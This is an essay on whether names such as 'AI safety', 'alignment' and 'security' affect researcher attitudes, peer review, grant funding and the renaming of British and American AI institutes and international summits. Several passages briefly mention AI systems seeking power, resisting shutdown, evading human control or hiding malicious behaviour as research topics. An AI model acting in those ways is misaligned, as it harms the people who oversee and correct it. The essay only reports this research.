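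Some researchers also simply disagree about the risks. In Field's survey, 43% thought that catastrophic risks were generally overstated, and 42% thought AGI was too far off to be worth worrying about. But 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have held both this view and the view that the risks are overstated. In the London survey, 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not consider it inevitable. The second group was much more likely to worry about hype. The two groups expect different things of the technology, and renaming the research is unlikely to change that.

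Interviews let a researcher explain an idea before asking for a reaction. Vael Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers in early 2022, most of them chosen from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences. The invitations asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety. As *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* describes, Gates asked about the alignment problem, a system's possible incentives to seek power or resist being switched off, and the researchers' interest in working on alignment. Gates followed up five or six months later.

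This procedure makes it less likely that someone rejects an idea just because they have never heard of it. But the interviewees were responding to Gates and Gates's explanations as well as to the idea, and few of those invited agreed to take part. According to Field, who drew the nine survey statements from 42 of these interviews, machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by people in their own field. If so, a sceptical researcher may care more about who is making the argument, and how, than about whether its title says "safety" or "alignment".

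### The division between safety and ethics researchers

Co-authorship shows whom researchers choose to work with, which may reveal more than their answers to a questionnaire. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 keywords for AI safety and 102 for AI ethics, and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. They classified papers with keywords from only one list as pure safety (45%) or pure ethics (46%), and the other 9.5% as mixed.

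They then classified authors by their papers and looked at the 4,564 who had written at least two. Their main result is that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were within one camp. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their ties with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, only about half of the ties would have been within one camp.

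The division is probably real, but 83.1% may exaggerate it. By Roytburg and Miller's count, 51% of the authors with two or more papers were mixed, so describing the field as two separate camps would leave out about half of its regular authors. The three percentages fit together exactly if every tie is between two safety researchers, two ethics researchers or one of each. So the calculation apparently excludes the mixed authors or assigns each to one side.

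Part of the result also follows from the method itself. Roytburg and Miller classify authors by the same papers that connect them, so two people who have only written with each other automatically get the same classification, and their tie counts as one within a camp. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, but this does not correct the problem, because shuffling breaks the link between co-authors' labels.

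Their other measures show a more modest separation. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. The figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so this reliance on a few authors is mostly a feature of the network as a whole.

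### Whether the two names cause the division

Roytburg and Miller give some reasons to think the names contribute to the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. The two camps work on several of the same problems in different vocabularies. Ethics researchers who want to make automated decisions understandable call this transparency, while safety researchers who study the inner workings of models call it interpretability. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They note that conferences tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, even at a conference founded to bring them together. A student who submits to the ethics track will meet ethics reviewers and, in time, ethics co-authors. On this account, a small initial difference in names could lead to largely separate professional networks.

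The other answer is that the names reflect a division that would exist without them. Many ethics researchers argue that attention to extinction diverts money and talent from helping people AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. The two groups also learned from different books and often trained in different disciplines. They would still disagree about which harms to address first if everyone adopted the name "responsible AI".

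The co-authorship data can't show which of these answers is right. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by their words, so they could not observe vocabulary and community separately. They also can't show which came first, because their data begin in 2020, when both names were already established. Nor do they compare their results with another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing, where people presumably also tend to write with colleagues in their own speciality.

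Disputes about priorities explain more of the division than the names do, because the disputes are specific and people on both sides can state them without using either name. But the names may explain why researchers who share a problem, such as understanding what a model has learned, so often work on it separately. A conference could test this by merging the two tracks for some randomly chosen topics and counting new collaborations.

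### The missing experiment

None of these surveys and interviews gave researchers the same work under different names. AI Impacts came closest when it varied the examples in its definition, but it kept the name constant. Field varied whole passages, which differed in their arguments, authors and tone.

The experiment would be fairly easy to run. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) randomly assigned 525 AI researchers to one of three versions of a scenario in which a company's AI model has subjective experience. The average answer differed by more than a point on a five-point scale between the control version and the version without safeguards. An experimenter could use the same design to compare three names for the email agent project: "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "constrained reinforcement learning". Each researcher could then say whether they would review the paper, join the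 project or recommend it for a grant.

The main difficulty is finding enough researchers. With about 170 per name, the experiment would reliably detect a difference of around 0.3 standard deviations. That is much smaller than the effect of removing the safeguards, but changing two or three words may have an even smaller effect. Detecting half that difference would take about four times as many researchers, or roughly 2,000 for three names. AI Impacts had 2,778 respondents in 2023 and already randomly assigns respondents different versions of its questions.

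## Peer review and grant records: which words go with acceptance and funding

Conferences and funders have judged many thousands of papers and applications that use different words, and those decisions had consequences, unlike answers to a questionnaire. But a word may correlate with success only because it is common in more successful kinds of research.

### "Neural networks" in the title

A neural network is a program built from many simple units, each of which computes a weighted average of its inputs. During training, the program adjusts the weights until its outputs match a set of correct examples. Neural networks had some impressive successes in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but then progress stalled. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, which separate two categories of examples by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side.

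*Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) reports that in 2000, organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) conference noticed that papers with "neural networks" in the title tended to be rejected, while those with "support vector machines" tended to be accepted.

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher, later recalled the correlation in Communications of the ACM as an inside joke. Neither account says how many papers the organisers counted or how large the difference was. The joke suggests that researchers believed in the correlation, and anyone who had heard the joke had a reason to choose another title.

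But neural networks and support vector machines are different methods, so the correlation concerns topics at least as much as names. A reviewer who thought neural networks were a dead end would have rejected the paper under any title. Malik writes that the few researchers who persisted had little success on the benchmark problems the field cared about. In 2003, Simard and colleagues got state-of-the-art results with a simple network that read handwritten digits, but Malik writes that computer vision researchers considered that dataset a toy.

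### CIFAR's programme and the name "deep learning"

The "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the many layers of units between a network's input and its output. Malik says the main design features have stayed the same since the 1980s. The change from "neural networks" to "deep learning" is therefore closer to a pure renaming than most, which may make the new name seem responsible for the method's recovery.

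But one important funder had already committed funding before the new name began to spread after 2006. In 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian institute that funds groups of scientists, accepted a research programme proposed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others. CIFAR (2024) gives its original name as "Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception". The programme aimed to understand how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. CIFAR describes the launch as a thaw in the "AI winter", when researchers did not yet agree that neural networks were feasible.

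The programme's name did not include "neural networks", "deep learning" or "artificial intelligence". It kept the word "neural", which hardly hid the subject but associated the work with brain research, where the word was unobjectionable. That may have made the proposal easier to approve. The name may also have been accurate, since the proposal was about brains as well as machines. CIFAR renewed the programme in 2008 and has since renamed it *Learning in Machines & Brains*.

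Hinton kept using the old name, "neural networks", when the new one appeared. His publication list at the University of Toronto includes two well-known papers from 2006, one in *Neural Computation* on "deep belief nets" and one in *Science* on "neural networks". If he was avoiding the old name, he did so selectively, perhaps because the general readers of *Science* didn't share the specialists' low opinion of it.

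### The 2012 ImageNet result

A contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories changed most minds in computer vision. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five best guesses. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton reached 85% accuracy, ten percentage points better than the previous winner. Krizhevsky presented it in Florence that October.

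Malik had been one of the sceptics. He remembers telling Hinton that computer vision researchers would need to see results on the real-world datasets they used. Even after Florence, they argued about whether the success would extend to other tasks, such as finding objects within a picture. Sceptics and believers tested this in their laboratories, and the answer was clear within a year or two.

Malik does not credit the name with persuading researchers like him. The dates support his account, though scientists may prefer to remember being won over by evidence. The term "deep learning" had been spreading for about six years before they were persuaded. The winning network also closely resembled those Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s. The main difference was size, with 60 million adjustable parameters compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998, and it learned from far more pictures.

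Specialists in machine learning seem to have changed their minds earlier. In 2010 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) listed its decisions by each paper's main keyword. Reviewers accepted about a quarter of all papers, but six of the ten under "deep architectures" and one of the eight under "neural networks". With so few papers, a gap this unusual would arise by chance about one time in fifteen. Counting secondary keywords also narrows the gap, to 10 of 17 against 10 of 36, which puts "neural networks" close to the average.

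By 2012 ICML had a category called "neural networks and deep learning", in which reviewers accepted 13 of 29 papers, or 45%, compared with 27% overall. The ImageNet result can't explain those decisions, because the conference ended on 1 July, three months before Krizhevsky's talk. Earlier results could explain them, such as the speech recognition network that Hinton's group trained in 2009, whose quality surprised even Hinton. The new category's name may also have helped, but authors with the newest methods were probably the most likely to choose it, so these figures can't separate the effect of the name from that of the work.

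### Words in 12,364 AI manuscripts

In a later and much larger study, the old words were associated with acceptance. If the new name had worked by concealing an unpopular method, those words should have continued to count against papers. In *Textual analysis of artificial intelligence manuscripts*, Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière (2019) analysed the titles, abstracts and introductions of 12,364 manuscripts, nearly all from three sections of an online archive between 2007 and 2017. They left out the methods and results because these contained too many formulas.

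They reduced words to stems, so that "learn" and "learning" counted as one. They then weighted each stem in each manuscript, giving it a higher weight the more often it appeared in that manuscript and a lower weight the more manuscripts contained it. In titles, the average weight of "neural" was 0.035 among accepted manuscripts and 0.021 among rejected ones. "Learn", "gradient" and "train" also went with acceptance, while stems such as "logic", "knowledg", "rule" and "fuzzi" (from "fuzzy logic", a way of reasoning with partial truths) went with rejection.

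The title stems "use", "base" and "system" also went with worse peer review outcomes, though reviewers are unlikely to object to the word "use" itself. Papers with "using" or "based on" in the title often apply a known method, so these stems probably marked a type of paper that reviewers found less interesting. The same may be true of "logic".

In the archive's artificial intelligence section, 10% of manuscripts counted as accepted, compared with 24% in the language section and 36% in the machine learning section. Any word typical of machine learning will therefore seem to improve the chance of acceptance when the sections are combined, even if it makes no difference within any of them.

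In most cases Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière also didn't know what the reviewers had decided. The dataset's creators had looked for manuscripts posted around the deadlines of major conferences and checked whether those conferences published them. They labelled the rest "probably-rejected". A paper on logic whose authors never sent it to any of these conferences could therefore count as a rejection.

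The two researchers also tested how well the words predicted the outcome, using a score where guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Titles scored 0.58, abstracts 0.65 and introductions 0.68. Titles scored 0.63 within the machine learning section alone, so differences between sections don't fully explain the results. But titles scored only 0.40 for the 427 submissions to ICLR 2017, a conference on learning methods, where the real decisions were available. Most papers at that conference were about neural networks, so the word "neural" could hardly have helped distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones.

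Accepted manuscripts also contained slightly more AI jargon than rejected ones. The difference was less than 0.1 standard deviations in titles, but in introductions it was 0.19 for manuscripts with an author at an American university and 0.40 for the others. This weakly supports the idea that reviewers respond better to a technical name such as "constrained reinforcement learning" than to a plain one. But experienced researchers probably both use more jargon and write better papers, which could also explain the difference.

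Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière call their results compatible with a bias towards fashionable topics, but they also offer an explanation without such a bias. If neural networks score higher on benchmarks, reviewers who value high scores will accept more neural network papers. Either way, "neural" was associated with acceptance in their results, whereas it was associated with rejection at NIPS in 2000. Since the word was the same, the reversal reflects changes in the method's record and reputation.

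### Promotional words in grant applications

Studies of grants cover science in general, and some include information about applicants that the conference data lack. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) covers both successful and unsuccessful applications, with 13,520 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and 3,210 from one American university to two government agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

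Peng and colleagues counted how often applications used any of 139 promotional words, such as "unique", "revolutionary" and "urgent". Other researchers had compiled the list by looking for adjectives that a writer could delete or replace with a neutral word without changing the information in the sentence. In a typical application, about one word in a hundred was promotional. The team then estimated how the chance of funding varied with the share of these words, adjusting for the applicant's publications, citations and previous grants, the amount requested, the length and readability of the text, the year and the type of grant. For the Danish applications, they could also adjust for age.

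At the Danish foundation, each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with 46% higher odds of funding. The estimated chance of success rose from 11% at the lowest share of promotional words to 21% at the highest. The pattern was similar in the American applications but less certain, because there were fewer of them.

Raising the share of promotional words by one percentage point is a large change. It would take a Danish application of average length from about 29 promotional words to 57. If the whole association were causal, adding a single promotional word would raise the chance of funding from the average of 16.8% to about 17.0%. A project's name might have a larger effect than one adjective in the text, since it appears in the title and indicates to reviewers what kind of work to expect, but the study did not examine names.

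*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) examined biomedical research separately, using 9,096 applications to the Danish foundation and 2,439 to the NIH. The odds ratios were 1.47 and 1.51 for each additional percentage point, nearly the same as before. This adds little independent confirmation, because the two teams overlap and the applications apparently come from the same records.

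Without any adjustment, promotional words made up 1.02% of the words in funded Danish applications and 0.98% in unfunded ones, a difference of about one word per application. The share varied little between applications, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Qiu and colleagues estimated that an application with a share one standard deviation above the average would have had roughly a 20% chance of funding instead of 17%. The applicant's academic record and past success with grants explained much more of the variation in funding.

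### What promotional words may stand for

Applicants with better projects may have more to promote. The list of promotional words includes "international", "interdisciplinary", "largest" and "first", which are sometimes plain facts. It also includes "safer" and "robust". In an AI safety application, "robust" is often a technical term, and a reviewer who likes the word may simply want robust systems.

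Peng and colleagues have some evidence that promotional words reflect merit. Danish applications with more promotional words cited unusual combinations of earlier research, a common measure of novelty. The papers from the funded projects also appeared in more prominent journals. The journals' average impact factor (roughly, how often other researchers cite their recent articles) was 6.9 when promotional words made up 1% of the application and 8.6 when they made up 2%.

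But novelty can't explain why these applications won more grants, because the novelty measure had no clear association with funding. The journals are also weak evidence of merit, because a scientist who is good at promoting a project to a foundation may be equally good at promoting the resulting paper to an editor.

To find out how promotional words might work, Peng and colleagues used a computer to replace them with neutral synonyms, such as "different" for "revolutionary". A language model trained on scientific text then rated how positive each version sounded. It rated 92% of the NIH applications and 88% of the NSF ones as less positive when every promotional word was replaced.

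This experiment removed flattering adjectives from the applications and changed nothing else, but no reviewer took part. As expected, the applications sounded less flattering without those words. The team's other results count somewhat against tone as the explanation. When one analysis included both overall positive tone and the share of promotional words, only the promotional words still predicted funding. The team hopes others will test directly whether the words influence reviewers.

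### Length, style and AI-written text

David Markowitz's 2019 study used a larger sample, 19,569 NSF projects according to the abstract on LibraryThing, but included no unsuccessful applications. He describes the findings in The Conversation's *Is there a financial relationship to what or how people communicate?* Longer summaries went with larger grants, at $372 per additional word, up to 681 words. Grants were also larger when the summary expressed more certainty and used fewer common words, although the NSF asks for plain writing.

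The first result works out to $37,200 more funding per 100 additional words, more likely because large projects take longer to describe than because the extra words bring in money. Markowitz warns that the relationships may not be causal. Every project in the sample had already won a grant, so the study can't show whether wording affects whether a project gets funded.

Results also differ between funders. Urquhart Cronish (2019) examined applications to Canada's main funder of natural science and engineering, mostly to see whether men and women write differently. The language of the applications poorly predicted the level of funding.

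The best adjustment for differences between applicants comes from research on AI writing tools. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, collected the NSF and NIH applications that two large American universities submitted between 2021 and 2025. They asked a language model to rewrite summaries from 2021, before such tools were common, and noted which words became more or less frequent. They used these differences to estimate how much of each later summary a language model had written or revised.

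They then compared each scientist's applications with others by the same scientist. This removes lasting differences between scientists in ability, reputation or style, which the other studies could only partly adjust for. At the NIH, an application at the 75th percentile of AI involvement was about four percentage points more likely to be funded than one at the 25th. At the NSF, there was no clear difference.

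Among applications from the same scientist, those with more AI involvement were also closer in subject to projects that NIH had funded the year before. Qian and colleagues checked whether AI tools simply make texts sound alike by measuring the 2021 summaries before and after rewriting. Rewriting barely changed the summaries' distance from earlier projects, so scientists who used AI more were probably also proposing more conventional ideas. NIH reviewers may have liked the smoother prose or the safer project, and Qian and colleagues do not interpret their result as causal.

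### Words as evidence and words as triggers

A word can predict success because it describes something reviewers rightly value. In 2014, British universities submitted nearly 7,000 case studies of how their research had benefited society, which counted for a fifth of their grade in a national assessment. Physics Today's *Language used in UK research case studies* (2015) reports that the physicist Paul Ginsparg found high scores where the words "million", "market" and "government" were frequent. An assessor who gave a high score to research that earned £10 million was probably responding to the money, so adding the word "million" to another case study would not have raised its score.

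Fashion can produce the same pattern. If a funder wants more work on language models, applicants who do that work will mention language models and win more grants. The phrase will then predict success in the grant records, but an applicant with a different project can't benefit from it without changing or misdescribing the project. Adjusting for citations and past grants does not remove this problem, because a researcher with many of both can have fashionable and unfashionable ideas.

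A reader's reaction is easier to attribute to a word itself when the reaction has nothing to do with what the word means in the text. Social Science Space's *You're Eyes May Widen at What Ted Cruz Designates as Woke* (2025) describes a $470,000 NSF grant for research on how mint plants evolved and spread across continents. Republicans on a US Senate committee included it among the grants they objected to as "woke". As far as the journalists could tell, the objection came from two words in the application, one of which was "diversify", which the scientists had used to write about biodiversity.

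The journalists inferred the cause, and a committee's objection is not the same as a lost grant. But the quality of the botany can't explain the objection, although it might explain a reviewer's score. People who search thousands of grants for suspect words are also much more likely to be misled by a name than a specialist who reads one whole application.

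## Funding calls and official renamings, 2023 to 2026

Funders specify in each call what they will pay for, and this determines which projects can compete. Governments make a similar choice when they name an institute. Since 2023, several have removed the word "safety" from an institute's name, usually giving a reason in the press release.

### What funding calls ask for

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures Foundation, issued a call for proposals titled *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The name covers any system with a part that learns from data, including drones as well as chatbots, and applicants did not need to hold any view about superintelligence. NSF wanted research that would ensure safety "with high levels of confidence". It said that greater accuracy and efficiency were not enough, because systems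 must also cope with extreme events and be monitored for unsafe behaviour.

NSF announced $10.9 million for the first projects. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that there were 11, so the average award was about $1 million. At least two projects used reinforcement learning. One built on a version that estimates the whole range of rewards an action might bring, instead of only the average. Researchers who would normally publish such work under a technical name could therefore win safety funding without changing their methods. The engineers with the hospital robot would also have had a reasonable case for funding, provided they could guarantee the collision limit.

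Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for this programme and filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", a different name from the one applicants saw. It evidently did not require the researchers to use its own term for the problem. But it had helped set up the programme and knew what the research was for, so it did not have to rely on the name to tell.

The donor has since changed the name of its area on "potential risks" to "Navigating Transformative AI", and in November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, mainly to reflect its growing work with other donors. Between those changes it still used the word "safety", offering about $40 million in early 2025 for "technical AI safety research" across a long list of research directions. At about the same time, Schmidt Sciences, another American philanthropy, gave $10 million to 27 projects under the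 name "AI Safety Science".

British public funders have used a wider range of names. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs speculative technology, chose "Safeguarded AI". The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, leads the Alignment Project and has a Challenge Fund. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes the fund. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* covers a separate laboratory that ministers announced in November 2024. The team with the email agent could approach any of these funders, but would have to emphasize a different part of the project for each.

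| Programme | Money | What it is meant to achieve | Closest part of the email project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million in first awards | Systems whose safety researchers can ensure with high confidence | The limit on leaks |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees for AI in critical settings | A proof that the limit holds |
| Alignment Project | Up to £27 million | AI systems that operate according to our goals | Leaks through the agent's own mistakes |
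| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Resistance to misuse, human oversight and a more resilient society | Human checks on what the agent sends |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8 million to begin with | Protection against adversaries who use AI | Instructions that outsiders hide in messages |

The Challenge Fund's name is a poor guide to what it funds. The government presented it as a fund for AI security, but when Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, launched it, he listed alignment and human oversight among the "key open questions in technical AI safety". An alignment researcher who saw the word "security" but not Hogarth's statement might not have applied.

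The sums do not show which name attracts the most money, because each programme had its own sponsor and purpose, and the decision to fund it came before its name.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the first international AI Safety Summit. According to the technology magazine eWeek, the institute was originally meant to explore all the risks of AI, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the remote possibility that people would lose control of it. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a security conference in Munich that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

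The UK government explained the new name in a press release from the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) gave the same reason in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The government also hoped that a "revitalised" institute would increase public confidence in AI and persuade more people to use it, but it offered no evidence that the word "security" would help.

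Officials were less clear about whether anything besides the name had changed. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. But the government also announced a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. If Hogarth was right, bias had never been more than a small part of the work, and the announcement mostly brought the official remit into line with practice, though the new remit was still narrower than the one from 2023.

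Critics responded to different parts of the announcement. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* focused on a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence. This objection to policy would have applied equally if the institute had kept its name. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* declared AI safety dead in a subheading and said the institute would now be dedicated to countering AI cyber threats.

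That prediction was wrong. The government had listed cyberattacks as one danger among several, and the institute continued to study problems that involve no attacker. The magazine's readers are computer security professionals, who use "security" to mean defence against cyberattacks, which may explain the mistake. This is a rare documented case where a false belief about the work accompanied a new official name, even though the press release announcing the name also described the work.

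Kyle gave a broader account ten days after the renaming. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he cited that year's *International AI Safety Report* and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In October 2025 Lloyd, a government minister in the House of Lords, included autonomous systems among the risks that the institute studies (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was researching how AI might come to evade human control and how prone models are to misaligned actions. Under the distinction that Lin and colleagues draw, research on risks from the models themselves is safety research, because those risks don't involve an attacker.

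The AI Security Institute kept most of its old subjects after the renaming and now describes them as security. Its website lists alignment and control among its research areas, along with cyber misuse and the safeguards that companies build into their models. The institute also studies how AI could influence people's views and how society could become more resilient. The list does not include bias. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) reports that in its first agenda under the new name, published in May 2025, the institute promised to tackle "the hardest technical challenges in AI security".

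The institute also grew, from about 30 technical staff in the spring of 2024 to more than 100. Its budget is now £66 million a year, which is hard to compare with the initial £100 million the government gave its predecessor taskforce in 2023, because that sum was not tied to a single year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. These figures don't indicate that the name helped. The government had been expanding the institute before 2025, and AI systems were becoming more capable and more worrying throughout the period.

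The new team on crime and the explicit exclusion of bias date from the day of the renaming, but they were policy decisions that Kyle could have made while keeping the word "safety". Without the new name, it would have been harder to signal to an audience of defence officials in Munich that the institute was on their side. That may have been the name's main use, though he did not say so.

Later events had even less to do with the name. In September 2026 the US government reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. The US had reportedly withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test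 latest AI models, minister says*. The institute may have lost and regained early access to models, which is essential to its work, within a few weeks and without a change of name. It has also kept its name while moving from the science department into the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page.

### The American institute's three names

The US AI Safety Institute, also founded in late 2023, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that sets measurement standards for American industry. The institute's vocabulary began to change before its name did. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a revised research agreement. The revision removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills that partners should contribute and made reducing "ideological bias"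 a priority for them.

A partner who works on fairness could hardly see this as only a change of wording, because the agreement dropped fairness and added another subject. The change came almost three months before the word "safety" was removed from the institute's name, so the new name cannot have caused it. More likely, both changes resulted from the change of president in January.

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The statement uses "safety" only in the institute's former name and does not repeat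 the request about ideological bias.

The tasks in Lutnick's statement mix old work with new policy. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The statement omits research on synthetic content, such as faked images. NIST had announced more than $11 million for such research in November 2024, when the institute hosted the first meeting of its foreign counterparts.

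Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article that the new name marked a shift in priorities from long-term risks and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition with other countries. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie published a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The institute's list of tasks supports both views. It still includes tests of dangerous capabilities, as the advocacy group had hoped, but it also includes protecting companies from foreign regulation, which gives the institute a different purpose from one that only tests their products.

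MacKenzie's group may also have had a tactical reason for its reading, since describing a testing centre as something a hostile government already supports can help it survive. The renaming may have helped protect CAISI's tests because the word "safety" no longer drew attention to them. No official has said this, and the published documents would look much the same if it were false.

The centre received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Garance Burke's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after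 a few months.

The names are unlikely to have caused this decline, because members of Congress were already asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, and Trump did not begin to promote "super intelligence" until late September. The centre's funding does not seem to have changed with its name either. It receives $10 million a year, and Congress had set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. The British institute gets about eight times as much.

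CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of CAISSI's senior officials will move to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money. Neither side cites the centre's name as a factor.

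Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their institutes' names within four months. The British institute grew and kept studying alignment, while the American one stayed small and communicated less publicly. Removing the word therefore does not by itself determine what happens to an institute. "Security" may have been a better name for winning support than "standards and innovation", but the two countries' governments and policies differ too much to test this well.

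### The summits and the international network

The international AI summits changed their names at about the same time. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea followed with the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Each host chose the agenda as well as the name. The French organisers, for example, gave much more time to investment, jobs and AI for the public good, so "safety" would not have described their meeting well.

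The US vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of the Bletchley conference two years earlier. He treated the old title as a sign of the policy he opposed. He couldn't have drawn this contrast if the Bletchley conference had been called something else, but his opinion of regulation would probably have been the same.

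The institutes had formed a network in November 2024. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) commits its members to "advance AI safety" and to help governments and societies understand the risks from advanced systems. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development.

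Both documents list the same ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Some of the work also predates the new name, since the members had finished a first joint testing exercise by their founding meeting. Britain became the coordinator.

Two simple reasons may have mattered more than the official one. By December 2025 neither Britain nor the United States still had an AI safety institute, so the old name no longer fit two of the most important members. American officials who had dropped the word "safety" at home would also have found it awkward to keep it abroad. A government can support "measurement" whether it fears AI or wants to sell it.

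The narrower name also has a drawback, because measuring what a system can do is only part of making it safe, and the founding statement had promised to suggest solutions as well. Since the change, members have met in Seoul and published a document on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. This work fits the new name well but would have fitted the old one too, so it is not clear that the network has given anything up.

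### "Super Intelligence" in American government

The broadest renaming is in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order exempts statutes and does not require agencies to alter old contracts or grants, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*.

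MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* gives the official reasons for the change. A week before the order, Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The White House added that the old term suggests a machine that merely imitates human intelligence, and that current systems do much more. Hindustan Times says the aim was to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, which many Americans blamed for higher electricity bills and lost jobs. The order doesn't mention that aim, though it says federal language should reflect the "limitless opportunities" the technology creates.

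Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* objects that a new name does not address those concerns. It also notes that researchers already use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense. The order defines super intelligence using the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-set goals, including an ordinary spam filter.

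Legally, only the name has changed, because the two terms cover exactly the same systems, but they may suggest very different things to the public. Trump chose the new name to make AI sound more impressive, and it may also make AI sound more dangerous. He seems to have noticed this problem. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in early December he said the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it.

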